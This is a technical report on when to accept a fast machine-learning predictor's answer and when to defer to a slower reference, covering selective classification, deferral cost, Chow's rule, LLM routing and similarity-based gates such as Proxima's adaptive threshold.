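# When to trust a fast learned predictor and when to call the slow reference: similarity gates, selective prediction and retraining

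## What a fast predictor, a slow reference and a gate are

Many systems in science, medicine and software have two ways of answering the same question. One is a machine-learning model that is fast and cheap but sometimes wrong. The other is a slower, more expensive source that people trust more, such as a physics simulation, a laboratory measurement, a larger model or a human expert. Using the slow source for every input would take too much time and money, but the fast model alone would make too many errors. So the builders add a rule for choosing which one to use for each input.

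In this report, the predictor is the fast model, which people who run simulations call a surrogate or an emulator. The reference is the slow source of answers. Machine-learning papers often call it the oracle, but that name overstates its accuracy, since radiologists misread scans and simulations rely on approximations. The gate is the rule that chooses between the two. For each input, it computes a numerical score and compares it with a threshold, which can be fixed or adjustable. Depending on which side of the threshold the score falls, the gate accepts the predictor's answer or defers the input to the reference.

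### Forces, scans and questions

Molecular dynamics simulates matter atom by atom. The program computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny step forward in time, and repeats. The most trusted forces come from quantum mechanics, often using density functional theory (DFT), and computing them takes most of the running time. In *Will it blend?*, Tynes, Chard and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to compute some of the forces in a simulation of a small silicon crystal with one atom missing. A step took about 4 seconds with DFT and about 0.2 seconds with the network.

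They trained two networks on different resamples of the same data and scored the networks' disagreement by how far the predicted forces were from the average of the two. The simulation used the networks' forces when the score was below the threshold and ran DFT when it was above. The threshold fell after large errors and rose after small ones during the run, and the team made the program use DFT at least 20% of the time. A run of 2,048 steps finished in 2.18 hours instead of 3.41. The density of the silicon was 2.163 grams per cubic centimetre, against 2.166 with DFT at every step, though density is not a sensitive test. The volume of the simulated crystal also showed fast oscillations that were absent from the pure DFT run, which the team attributed to the abrupt switching between the networks and DFT.

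In a hospital, the reference is a person, such as a radiologist. A classifier examines every scan, the system records its finding if the score is good enough, and the radiologist reads the rest. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, found more studies of medical uses than of any other kind, most of them on diagnosis. It describes a breast-tumour detector whose developers chose thresholds to limit the number of rejected cases, because each one meant manual work. The doctor's time is the scarce resource here, and the predictor's running cost hardly matters.

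The reference can also be another model. A company might answer customers' questions with a small language model and send the harder ones to a larger model that costs more per question. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, call this dynamic model selection. In their example, which involves small connected devices, a predictor that needs little energy and few input features handles most cases. A gate has to pick out the difficult cases for a predictor that uses every feature.

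### Coverage, deferral rate and selective risk

Three numbers describe how a gate performs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the gate accepts the predictor's answer. The deferral rate is one minus coverage. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs. Loss is the designer's chosen measure of error, such as a difference in force for the silicon crystal, or 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

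Take ten inputs, a score for which lower means safer, and a threshold of 0.35.

| Input | Score | Predictor's answer | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | right | accept |
| 2 | 0.05 | right | accept |
| 3 | 0.08 | right | accept |
| 4 | 0.11 | wrong | accept |
| 5 | 0.15 | right | accept |
| 6 | 0.22 | right | accept |
| 7 | 0.31 | right | accept |
| 8 | 0.38 | wrong | defer |
| 9 | 0.47 | right | defer |
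| 10 | 0.63 | wrong | defer |

The gate accepts seven of the ten inputs, so coverage is 0.7 and the deferral rate is 0.3. One of the seven accepted answers is wrong, so the selective risk is 1/7, or about 0.14. Without the gate, the error rate would have been 0.3. The predictor was wrong on two of the three deferred inputs. It was right on the third, input 9, so that call to the reference was unnecessary.

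Moving the threshold changes all three numbers at once:

| Threshold | Accepted | Coverage | Deferral rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| 0.35 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2/9 ≈ 0.22 |
| no gate | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 3/10 = 0.30 |

A stricter threshold reliably lowers the selective risk only if the score ranks the inputs well. Tightening the threshold from 0.35 to 0.25 removes a right answer (input 7) and keeps the wrong one at input 4, so the risk goes up. Input 4 has a low score even though its answer is wrong, so no threshold above 0.11 removes it.

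Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the same quantities for a whole population of inputs. Let $f$ be the predictor, $\ell$ the loss, and $g(x)$ a function equal to 1 when the gate accepts input $x$ and 0 when it does not. With $E$ for the average over inputs $X$ and their true answers $Y$,

$$\text{coverage} = E[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{E[g(X)]}.$$

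They measured both on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that classified 93.5% of the images correctly. The error on accepted test images was 4.9% at 96% coverage, 1.5% at 85% and 0.9% at 79%. The score was just the network's highest output value, and here it ranked the images well enough for the error to fall steadily as coverage fell.

A designer can cap selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both approaches. In the toy example, capping risk at 0.15 gives a threshold of 0.35, while requiring at least 80% coverage gives a threshold of 0.50.

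In operation, nobody has the column of right and wrong answers, because the gate's purpose is to avoid running the reference on the inputs it accepts. Operators can read off the deferral rate at any time, but measuring the selective risk requires true answers. These can come from a calibration set, meaning labelled inputs that the developers kept out of training, or from an audit, in which the operators run the reference on some accepted inputs anyway.

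### Ambiguity and novelty

A gate can have two quite different grounds for turning an input away, and Hendrickx and colleagues build their survey around the difference.

Ambiguity rejection is for regions where the predictor fails to capture the true relation between input and answer, and where more data of the same kind would not help. Usually this happens because the input does not determine the answer. If two patients have identical measurements but only one is ill, a classifier that uses only those measurements must get one of them wrong. The survey also counts a model being too simple for its task as ambiguity. If the true boundary between two classes is curved and the model can only draw a straight line, it will misclassify some inputs however many examples it is trained on.

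Novelty rejection withholds predictions for inputs that differ too much from anything in the training data. Such inputs can occur because the training set had gaps, a sensor broke, the world changed after the developers collected the data, or someone built the input to deceive the model. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system whose gate withholds predictions for patients younger than those in the training data. The training data contain little evidence of whether the predictor works for such patients.

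Novelty and ambiguity involve different kinds of uncertainty, which Hendrickx and colleagues illustrate with an example from earlier work, a coin that may be unfair. Before the first toss, nobody knows how likely heads is. Enough tosses will settle that, but the result of the next toss will still be uncertain. Statisticians call uncertainty that data can reduce epistemic, and uncertainty that remains aleatoric. Novelty falls under epistemic uncertainty, while ambiguity is mostly aleatoric. The two surveys disagree about the errors of a model that is too simple. Hendrickx and colleagues count them as ambiguity, whereas Ruggieri and Pugnana limit ambiguity to randomness in the answer itself and treat a poor choice of model as a reason to switch to another one.

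Whether the reference can help depends on why the prediction is uncertain. If the predictor is too simple, a better model helps. If the input is novel, the reference's answer can serve as both the result and a new training example. But if the input doesn't determine the answer, a reference that works from the same input can't settle it either. It needs more information, such as the result of a further medical test that the doctor can order and the classifier never receives.

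Deferring can do harm when the reference's own answers are noisy. In *Autonomous atomistic-continuum coupling through uncertainty-aware active learning* (2026), a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction replaces atom-level simulations inside a larger simulation. Whenever the variance exceeds a threshold, the program runs the atom-level simulation and the model learns from the result. These results vary randomly from run to run. Lowering the threshold increased the number of atom-level runs more than proportionally. Once the threshold fell below the random variation in the results, the model began to give unreasonable predictions, probably because it was fitting the noise.

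A predictor may still be right when either ground applies, by extrapolating correctly to a novel input or guessing right on an ambiguous one. It may also be wrong when neither applies. Input 4 looked ordinary and got a good score, but the predictor's answer was wrong.

### Abstaining and deferring

Much of the literature covers only abstaining, where the system returns "don't know" when the gate rejects an input, and doesn't address what happens next. A machine that sorts banknotes can abstain by dropping a doubtful note into a reject tray, and a chatbot can abstain by declining a question. The silicon simulation can't abstain, because it needs a force to move the atoms. It has to defer, which means that another source supplies the answer in place of the predictor.

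Whether a system abstains or defers changes what counts as a good gate. Coverage and selective risk completely describe the performance of a system that abstains, but for one that defers, they leave out the reference's mistakes and running time. Suppose that at the 0.35 threshold the reference answers inputs 8 and 10 correctly and gets input 9 wrong. The selective risk is still 1/7, but the whole system has given two wrong answers out of ten, and one of them replaced a correct answer from the predictor.

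A gate that abstains only has to estimate how reliable the predictor is, but one that defers should compare the predictor's reliability with the reference's. If a classifier is right on 70% of a certain kind of scan and the radiologist on 60%, a gate that estimates only the classifier's accuracy may well send those scans to the radiologist and make the results worse. Learning-to-defer methods train the gate on the errors of both. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) also distinguishes learning to defer from abstention by its fallback, usually a human expert, whose performance the method models explicitly.

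### A short history

The reject option is older than most of machine learning. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) treated reading badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory and looked for the system with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between error and rejection rates, assuming that the designer knows the underlying probabilities. Rejecting inputs for their distance from the training data came later; both surveys trace it to work of the 1980s and 1990s. Weather and climate modellers reached a similar arrangement when they trained neural networks to emulate slow physics routines and kept the original routine as a fallback for inputs on which a check predicted a large error. In 2017 Geifman and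 El-Yaniv applied selective classification to deep networks. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, their method accepted almost 60% of images and guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the correct label would be missing from the network's five best guesses on at most 2% of those accepted. Work on learning to defer followed, with a paper by Madras and colleagues in 2018 on the joint accuracy and fairness of a model and a human, and one by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020 on training the predictor and gate together.

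### Four responses to a doubtful input

Someone building such a system can choose among four ways to handle inputs the predictor may get wrong, and can combine them.

A similarity gate scores each input by how close it is to the training data. It doesn't use the predictor's output, so it works with any predictor and can run first, which avoids running the predictor on inputs the gate rejects. For the same reason, it doesn't use the predictor's known mistakes. Hendrickx and colleagues note that designers use gates that are separate from the predictor almost only to reject novel inputs.

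The gate can instead use an estimate of the predictor's error. This estimate may come from the predictor's own confidence, disagreement among several models, or a second model that learns from past mistakes. Answering only where the expected error is low is called selective prediction. Such a gate can catch ambiguous inputs if the error estimate is reliable, but it often isn't on inputs unlike the training data.

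When a missing answer does little harm, abstaining without a fallback is the response that uses the fewest resources. Retraining works on a longer timescale than the other three responses, because it changes the predictor for later inputs while the gate still handles the current one. The reference's answers to deferred inputs can be used directly as training examples.

The two kinds of gate can lead to opposite decisions about the same input. A scan from an unfamiliar machine may be easy to read, while a scan much like thousands in the training set may be hard to read because healthy and diseased tissue look alike in it. The control system that Tynes and colleagues extended lets the user choose between the spread among several networks' predictions and the distance from the current state to the training points as the gate's score.

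## Working out what deferral costs and when it pays

A gate saves time on each input it accepts and wastes a little on each one it defers, because a deferred input uses the predictor, the gate and the reference. Let $t_P$, $t_G$ and $t_R$ be the time each of them takes on one input, and let $d$ be the deferral rate. If the predictor and the gate run on every input, the average input takes $t_P + t_G + d\,t_R$. With the reference alone it would take $t_R$, so

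$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{t_R}{t_P + t_G + d\,t_R}.$$

Here are the results for a predictor twenty times faster than the reference and a gate that takes no time. The last column shows the results if the predictor also took no time.

| Deferral rate | Time per input (reference = 1) | Speed-up | Speed-up with an instant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 20 | unlimited |
| 10% | 0.15 | 6.7 | 10 |
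| 20% | 0.25 | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.8 | 2 |

The deferral rate $d$ limits the speed-up to $1/d$, however fast the predictor is. At a deferral rate of 20%, doubling the predictor's speed raises the speed-up from 4 to 4.4, while halving the deferral rate raises it to 6.7.

Measured gains are often modest for this reason. *Proxima* (Zamora, Ward and colleagues, 2021) simulated a methane molecule at ten temperatures, using a learned model in place of a quantum-mechanical energy calculation whenever the molecule's shape was close enough to recent ones. The runs were between 1.02 and 5.52 times faster, counting the time for the gate and for retraining. The harmonic mean speedup was 1.64, so a run took on average 61% of its original time.

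Much larger savings are possible when the predictor quickly learns the whole range of inputs. In *Autonomous atomistic-continuum coupling through uncertainty-aware active learning*, the model took over nearly all the calculations after 5 to 10 time steps of the larger simulation. The number of atom-level runs fell by two to three orders of magnitude, but this introduced errors of typically 10 to 20% in the total flow of mass to the surface.

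### Counting the training data

The formula leaves out the cost of building the predictor. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026), a study of learned models of fluid flow, therefore reports a break-even number of queries next to the raw speed ratio. Suppose the developers run the reference $N$ times to make training data and then spend a time $t_{\text{train}}$ on training. Adding a gate to the study's calculation gives a break-even point of

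$$Q^* = \frac{N\,t_R + t_{\text{train}}}{(1-d)\,t_R - t_P - t_G}.$$

If the training data takes 1,000 reference runs and training takes as long as another 50, a system using the predictor from the table makes up its development time after about 1,100 queries with no deferral, 1,400 if it defers 20% of queries, and 2,300 if it defers 50%. The study's own count leaves out the search for good network settings, so the actual development time is longer.

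Training runs are pure overhead if nobody wanted their results for anything else. *Learning Everywhere* (Fox, Glazier and colleagues, 2019) proposed a formula for "effective speedup" that counts these runs as useful output. That is reasonable for reference calls on deferred inputs, which supply an answer as well as a training example, but less so for a large data set made only for training. One training set described in the paper took about 28 million processor hours.

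### Chow's rule

Speed alone can't show whether a reference call is worth making, because the errors it prevents have a cost too. Chow's rule weighs the two for each input. Put errors and reference calls into the same unit, such as money. Accepting the predictor's answer to input $x$ costs the predictor's expected loss, $L_P(x)$. Deferring costs the price of a call, $c$, plus the expected loss of the reference's own answer, $L_R(x)$. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

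$$L_P(x) > c + L_R(x).$$

Chow's original rule included a penalty for rejecting an input but no term for what happened to it afterwards. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the version that includes the reference's loss and state that it is optimal for a fixed predictor. If the decision on one input has no effect on the others, choosing the option with the lower loss for each input, counting any deferral penalty, also minimizes the total. In a simulation, an accepted force moves the atoms and changes the next input, so the rule is only an approximation.

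Suppose an error costs 100, a reference call costs 5, and the reference is wrong 1% of the time. If the predictor's probability of error is $p$, accepting costs $100p$ and deferring costs $5 + 100 \times 0.01 = 6$. The gate should defer when $p$ exceeds 6%.

We can use the same numbers to work out when a gate is worth having. Say the predictor is wrong on 8% of inputs and has a negligible running cost. The average cost per input is then 8 if the predictor handles everything and 6 if the reference does. A gate that accepts 80% of inputs, with an error rate of 2% among them, lowers the average to $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 6 = 2.8$. But if the gate's score is no better than chance, the error rate among accepted inputs is still 8% and the average is 7.6, so it would be better to use the reference for everything.

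The threshold depends on how accurate the reference is on each input. If radiologists misread 1% of ordinary scans but 20% of difficult ones, the threshold for the difficult scans is 25%, so a prediction with a 15% chance of being wrong should be kept. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) that ranking inputs by the predictor's true probability of being right is optimal if the reference's error rate is the same on every input. This ranking can fail if the reference is a specialist that does well on only some inputs. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which the rejection cost can vary by input.

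The gate only needs to determine whether the error probability is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2, where any class probability above 0.8 leads to the same decision, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Wrong decisions near the threshold also add little cost. In the earlier example, accepting an input with a 7% chance of error costs 1 more than deferring it, while accepting one with a 50% chance costs 44 more.

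### A limit on calls instead of a price

Often nobody can put a price on a call to the reference. A hospital has only so many radiologist hours, and a research group can't extend its allocation of computer time. In such cases, the designer can cap the deferral rate and minimize the expected loss under that cap. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method of this kind by Pietraszek and a variant that limits each class's rejection rate separately.

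A cap on reference calls leads to the same kind of rule as a price per call. The gate ranks the inputs by how much loss a reference call would save, $L_P(x) - L_R(x)$, and defers from the top until the calls run out. If a clinic can read 50 scans out of 1,000 and the fiftieth-largest saving is 12, the gate defers the same scans as it would at a price just under 12. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, every cap on the deferral rate corresponds to some price per call.

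Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, prove a similar result for choosing among several language models on a budget. The best policy picks the model with the highest estimated quality minus $\lambda$ times its cost, where the budget determines $\lambda$. If several models tie, the policy may have to choose among them at random to spend exactly the budget. Ties are common when the quality estimate depends only on a broad category, such as whether a question is about mathematics or code.

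When calls have a price and a limit, the limit matters only if more calls are worth their price than the limit allows. If a clinic can order 50 readings at a cost of 5 each, but a reading would save more than 5 on only 30 scans, it should leave the other 20 readings unused. A threshold chosen in advance keeps calls within the limit only on average, so a day with many difficult scans can still overload the readers.

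### Which error to count

The designer can measure the predictor's error as its distance from the truth, as its distance from the reference's answer, or as the extra error from using the predictor instead of the reference, which is the predictor's distance from the truth minus the reference's. These measures can disagree. Suppose a predictor and a simulation both estimate the peak temperature of two machine parts, and the designer will tolerate an error of 2 degrees.

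| | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| True temperature | 80 | 80 |
| Reference | 83 | 84 |
| Predictor | 79 | 84.5 |
| Distance from the truth | 1 | 4.5 |
| Distance from the reference | 4 | 0.5 |
| Extra error | −2 | 0.5 |

A gate that measures distance from the reference would defer part A and get a worse answer. A gate that measures distance from the truth would defer part B, making a slow call that improves the answer by only half a degree. The extra error is within the tolerance for both parts. It is never larger than either distance, so a gate that uses it defers the fewest inputs at the same tolerance.

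Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) use the extra error in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. This fits Chow's rule, which also compares the losses of the predictor and the reference. But the extra error puts no limit on how wrong an accepted answer can be, as part B shows. If the application requires an answer within 2 degrees of the truth, part B needs a better reference or should get no answer.

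Computing the extra error requires true answers as well as both models' outputs. Many simulations have no separate true answers to compare with, so developers use the difference between the predictor's output and the reference's. Zamora's team did this, letting the user set a maximum average difference between the predicted and quantum-mechanical energies. But this measure penalizes a predictor for avoiding one of the reference's mistakes.

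Hendrickx and colleagues note that the tolerance is usually zero for classification, because an answer is either right or wrong. Numerical predictions are almost never exactly right, so they need a tolerance above zero.

### Average error, share of large errors, or worst case

A limit on error can apply to the average error, the share of errors above a tolerance, or the largest error. Imagine two gates that each accept 100 answers. With the first, every answer is off by 1 degree. With the second, 98 answers are off by 0.5 degrees and two are off by 25.5. The average error is 1 degree for both. At a tolerance of 2 degrees, the first gate has no violations and the second has 2%. The largest error is 1 degree for the first gate and 25.5 for the second.

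Limiting the average error makes sense when the application adds up many predictions, as in an estimate of a city's total energy use. The errors may partly cancel in the total, unless they all go the same way. In diagnosis, each answer affects a different patient, and a good result for one doesn't make up for a bad result for another, so it is better to limit the share of unacceptable errors. Uddin and colleagues let a designer choose the error tolerance separately from the share of errors that may exceed it. They set the gate's threshold on a calibration set to keep that share below its limit with a chosen confidence.

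The worst case matters when one bad answer can do harm that later answers can't undo, as when a controller moves a robot arm near a person. Testing on a sample can't bound the worst error, because the sample may not include the input that causes it. The designer therefore needs a safeguard that applies to every input, such as a physical limit on the output.

Some results depend on more than the average error, even when no single error is disastrous. In the methane simulations, the molecule's radius of gyration, which measures how spread out its atoms are, depended on the accuracy of every step. Zamora and colleagues calculated it after each run to check their limit on the average energy error. With their adjustable threshold, the mean error in the radius was below 0.00126 ångströms. With a fixed threshold, the average energy error exceeded the limit at every temperature above 600 kelvin,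 and the radii were less accurate.

### Running the gate before or after the predictor

When a gate that needs only the input runs first, the average time per input is $t_G + (1-d)\,t_P + d\,t_R$, which saves $d\,t_P$ compared with running the predictor on every input. If the predictor is twenty times faster than the reference and the deferral rate is 20%, the speed-up rises only from 4 to 4.2.

The difference is larger when the predictor is slow. If the predictor takes a quarter as long as the reference and the gate defers 80% of inputs, running the predictor before the gate takes 1.05 times as long as using the reference for everything. Running the gate first reduces this to 0.85 times. *Pangu-ACE* (2026) describes a system for educational questions in which a 1-billion-parameter model goes first and a 7-billion-parameter model takes over when necessary. The larger model handled 80.3% of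 requests, and the average response took 26.35 seconds, compared with 18.33 seconds for an earlier system that always used the larger model, though the quality score rose from 0.457 to 0.538.

A gate that runs after the predictor takes longer than one that runs before it, but it can examine the predictor's answer. *HARISSA* (2026) compares the two approaches for language models of three sizes. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a system that chose a model before any answer was written was 77.3% accurate. A system that also checked the answers was 81.8% accurate, with a similar response time. The first system returned wrong answers from the smallest model that the second would have passed to the next larger one. *SATER* (2025) also reports that gating after the answer generally works better. One reason, according to *LLM Router* (2026), is that two questions can look alike while only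 one of them exposes a particular model's weakness.

Several methods offer some of the benefits of both. In *LLM Router*, a small open model reads the question without answering it, and the gate uses that model's internal activity to predict whether another model will be right. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a system that sorts questions into groups, doesn't give small models the groups they usually get wrong, and checks their answers to the rest. Dekoninck's team developed a method that reconsiders the choice of model after each answer and can skip models. It improved performance by up to 8% on one benchmark and 14% on another.

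An input-only gate can learn from the predictor's past errors instead of measuring similarity. Uddin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize inputs on which a decision tree would do nearly as well as a collection of 1,500 trees. Running the classifier took about a thousandth as much work as running the large collection. At most 20% of the inputs the gate accepted were allowed to exceed a set tolerance for extra error. Across 35 data sets, it accepted 66% of inputs at a tolerance of 2 units, 24% at 0.5 units, and none when the tree had to beat the large collection by at least 1 unit. The gate ranked inputs only slightly better than chance, and at the loosest tolerance 82% of all inputs were already within the limit. If the extra error comes from noise that can't be predicted from the input, no input-only gate can do much better.

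## Gating on similarity to the training data

Accepting the predictor's answer near its training data makes sense if small changes in the input cause only small changes in the answer. Let $f(u)$ and $r(u)$ be the predictor's and the reference's answers to a new input $u$, and let $x$ be the nearest training input, at distance $d$. If the predictor's answer changes by at most $K_f$ per unit of distance and the reference's by at most $K_r$, then

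$$|f(u)-r(u)| \le |f(x)-r(x)| + (K_f+K_r)\,d.$$

Suppose the predictor is off by 0.1 at $x$, and neither its answer nor the reference's changes by more than 2 per unit of distance, so $K_f = K_r = 2$. At a distance of 0.05 from $x$, the error can't exceed 0.1 + (2 + 2) × 0.05 = 0.3. Developers rarely know $K_f$ and $K_r$, so they usually can't calculate this bound. If the reference's answer jumps between neighbouring inputs, $K_r is enormous, and the bound is too loose to be useful even at short distances.

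### The case for similarity

A designer can build a similarity gate from the training inputs alone. It needs no record of the predictor's errors, which would take reference calls to collect, and no examples of the inputs it should reject. This helps most at the start of a project, when few errors are known. The gate can also run before the predictor.

The strongest argument for gating on similarity is that, far from the training data, the predictor's own confidence may have little to do with its accuracy. *Efficient Exploration of Chemical Kinetics* (Goswami, 2025) tested a Gaussian process, a model that attaches a standard deviation to each prediction, by giving it 28 points along a random walk over a mathematical test surface. If the standard deviations were right, about 68% of the true values would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. When the program retuned the model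 after every new point, the share was often close to zero in areas away from the data. Keeping the settings fixed made the standard deviations steadier, but they were still poorly calibrated. The distance to the nearest data point doesn't depend on these settings, so retuning the model can't distort it.

### Four similarity scores

The simplest score is a range box. The gate stores the smallest and largest training value of each feature and accepts $u$ if

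$$\min_i x_{ik} \le u_k \le \max_i x_{ik} \quad \text{for every feature } k.$$

Checking whether each feature falls within its range in the training data takes almost no time, but it misses unusual combinations because it checks each feature separately. If the patients in the training data are 150 to 195 cm tall and weigh 45 to 120 kg, the gate accepts someone who is 195 cm tall and weighs 45 kg.

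The nearest-neighbour distance, $d(u) = \min_i \lVert u - x_i \rVert$, takes combinations of feature values into account, but it depends on the units of the features and includes features that have no effect on the answer. A single stray training example can make every input near it seem similar to the training data. The search also takes longer as the training set grows.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the centre of the training data, and gives less weight to directions in which the data vary widely:

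$$d_M(u) = \sqrt{(\phi(u)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(u)-\mu)}.$$

Here $\phi(u)$ is a list of features, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of those features in the training data. The features often come from an inner layer of the predictor's neural network. Part of the predictor then has to run before the gate, and if the network has already discarded a difference between two inputs, the gate can't detect it. The formula also treats the training data as a single cloud, so the gate can't detect a gap in the middle.

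A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the training data. With a common choice of similarity function, it accepts $u$ if

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \exp\!\left(-\gamma \lVert u-x_i\rVert^2\right) \ge \xi.$$

The sum is large when $u$ is close to training inputs with large weights $\alpha_i$. Training sets most of the weights to zero, so the gate compares $u$ only with the remaining inputs, called support vectors. The parameter $\gamma$ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The gate accepts inputs in real gaps in the data if $\gamma$ is too small, and rejects ordinary inputs that fall between training examples if it is too large.

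The comparison of the four uses a training set with two features and two groups of four points. The first group is (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the second is the first shifted by 8 in both features. The last column uses equal weights of 1/8 and $\gamma = 0.1$, which simplifies what a support vector machine would learn. Inputs more similar to the training data have higher values in that column but smaller distances.

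| New input | Range box | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Weighted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), middle of the first group | inside | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| (5, 5), gap between the groups | inside | 5.0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| (1, 9), unseen combination | inside | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.003 |
| (12, 12), beyond the second group | outside | 3.6 | 1.74 | 0.09 |

The range box accepts both the gap and the unseen combination. The Mahalanobis distance is 0 in the gap, the lowest possible value, although it is between 1.32 and 1.50 at the training points. The other two scores separate the first input from the rest, but weighted similarity does so only with a suitable $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.01$, weighted similarity is higher in the gap (0.72) than in the middle of the first group (0.63).

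If inputs near (1, 1) are ambiguous, a gate using any of the four scores will accept them anyway.

### Proxima's moving threshold

The right distance threshold can change while a program is running. Zamora and colleagues built Proxima to adjust it automatically. Their methane simulation repeatedly makes a small random change to the molecule, calculates the new energy and decides whether to keep the change. The reference calculation takes about half a second. At each step, Proxima does the following:

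1. It converts the molecule's shape into 15 numbers that depend on the charges of the atomic nuclei and the distances between them. Rotating the whole molecule leaves these numbers unchanged.
2. It finds the distance $d$ to the nearest of the last $N$ shapes for which it ran the reference.
3. If $d$ is below the current threshold $T_k$, it returns the predictor's energy. If the previous step used the reference, it retrains the predictor first.
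4. Otherwise it runs both the predictor and the reference, returns the reference's energy, and stores the shape, both energies and the distance.
5. After each reference call, it updates the threshold.

Zamora (2022), in *Machine Learning for Performance Acceleration and Prediction in Scientific Computing*, explains the last step in full. The user chooses a limit $\tilde\mu$ on the mean absolute error. Proxima calculates $\mu_k$, the predictor's mean absolute error on the last $N$ stored shapes, and assumes that error is proportional to the threshold, $\mu = \alpha T$. The new threshold is

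$$T_{k+1} = T_k - \frac{\mu_k - \tilde\mu}{\alpha_{k+1}}.$$

If the limit is 0.002 electronvolts (eV), the recent error is 0.0025 eV and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the threshold falls by 0.05, say from 0.50 to 0.45. If the recent error were 0.0015 eV, the threshold would rise from 0.50 to 0.55. Zamora's written explanation reverses these directions, and the printed regression for $\alpha$ gives the inverse of $\alpha$, so anyone rebuilding the controller should follow the equation.

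Error isn't proportional to distance. Earlier work on a similar problem found that error grew with the square of the distance, and in the methane runs the same threshold gave larger errors at higher temperatures. Proxima therefore re-estimates $\alpha$ from recent results at every update. It also limits each change in the threshold to 0.1, so that a poor estimate can't cause large swings.

The controller learns only from deferred inputs, which all lie beyond the threshold, because only those have a reference answer. If error grows with distance from the training data, the predictor's error is larger on these inputs than on accepted ones, so the threshold stays conservative. But if the predictor makes large errors close to the training data for some other reason, the controller can't detect them.

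To find the best fixed threshold for comparison, the team made 221 trial runs at 500 and 1,000 kelvin with different thresholds and retraining intervals. Only 23 runs met the limits on both error and time, and only four settings did so at both temperatures. The fastest of these used a threshold of 0.3 and retrained after every 50 new reference results. In the final runs, this fixed threshold exceeded the error limit above 600 kelvin, and by more than 50% at 1,000 kelvin. Proxima stayed within the limit at all ten temperatures.

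The fixed setting had passed its trial at 1,000 kelvin. The trials replayed a path the molecule had already followed using reference energies, whereas in the final runs the predictor's energies influenced where the molecule went next. That difference may explain the failure and is a good reason to test a gate inside the running system.

Proxima's speed-up depends heavily on the error limit. The largest speed-up, 5.52 times, came with the loosest of the five limits tested, 0.006 eV, which is three times the limit used in the temperature comparison. Calculating distances took up to 9% of the running time and retraining took up to 60%, while the controller took about 10 microseconds per step.

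Methane is an easy case for a distance score because it has only five atoms. Zamora kept the moving threshold for a later simulation of melting aluminium but replaced distance with the spread among several models' predictions. Tynes and colleagues built on the same controller for their silicon simulation and added a way to switch smoothly between the networks and DFT.

### A trust radius that grows with the data

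A threshold can also depend on how much data the predictor has. Goswami uses such a threshold in a search for saddle points, the energy barriers that largely determine how fast a chemical reaction goes. The standard search method calls a quantum-mechanical reference throughout. Goswami's version trains a Gaussian process during the search and uses it for most steps, as long as each step stays within a trust radius of the nearest known structure.

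With $n$ reference results and a molecule of $N$ atoms, the radius is

$$\Theta = \min\!\left\{T_{\min} + \Delta T\,(1-e^{-kn}),\ \max\!\left(a_{\text{floor}}, \frac{a}{\sqrt{N}}\right)\right\}.$$

The first part starts near $T_{\min}$ and grows with the number of results, by at most $\Delta T$. The second part is a ceiling that depends on the molecule's size. Suppose $T_{\min}$ is 0.1 ångströms, $\Delta T$ is 0.4, and half of the growth happens in the first 10 results. The first part is then 0.3 after 10 results and 0.4 after 20. If the ceiling is 0.35, the radius stops growing there. When a proposed step goes beyond the radius, the program rejects it, runs the reference at that point and adds the result to the training data.

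Proxima lowers its threshold when errors rise, but this radius can keep growing even if the predictor is inaccurate. Goswami's search can tolerate this because it checks the final structure with the reference before reporting it, so a bad prediction along the way is more likely to waste time than to produce a false saddle point.

The rule also needs a sensible measure of distance. An earlier version of the method compared the gaps between numbered atoms. In a water molecule, swapping the labels of the two hydrogen atoms could produce a large distance between physically identical structures. Goswami's new measure instead matches atoms of the same element so that they have to move as little as possible:

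$$D(x,x') = \max_t\ \frac{1}{N_t}\,\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\left\lVert r_{i,t}-r'_{\pi(i),t}\right\rVert.$$

For each element $t$, the formula finds the best pairing $\pi$ of its $N_t$ atoms and takes their average movement. The distance is the largest of these averages. Relabelling identical atoms no longer changes it.

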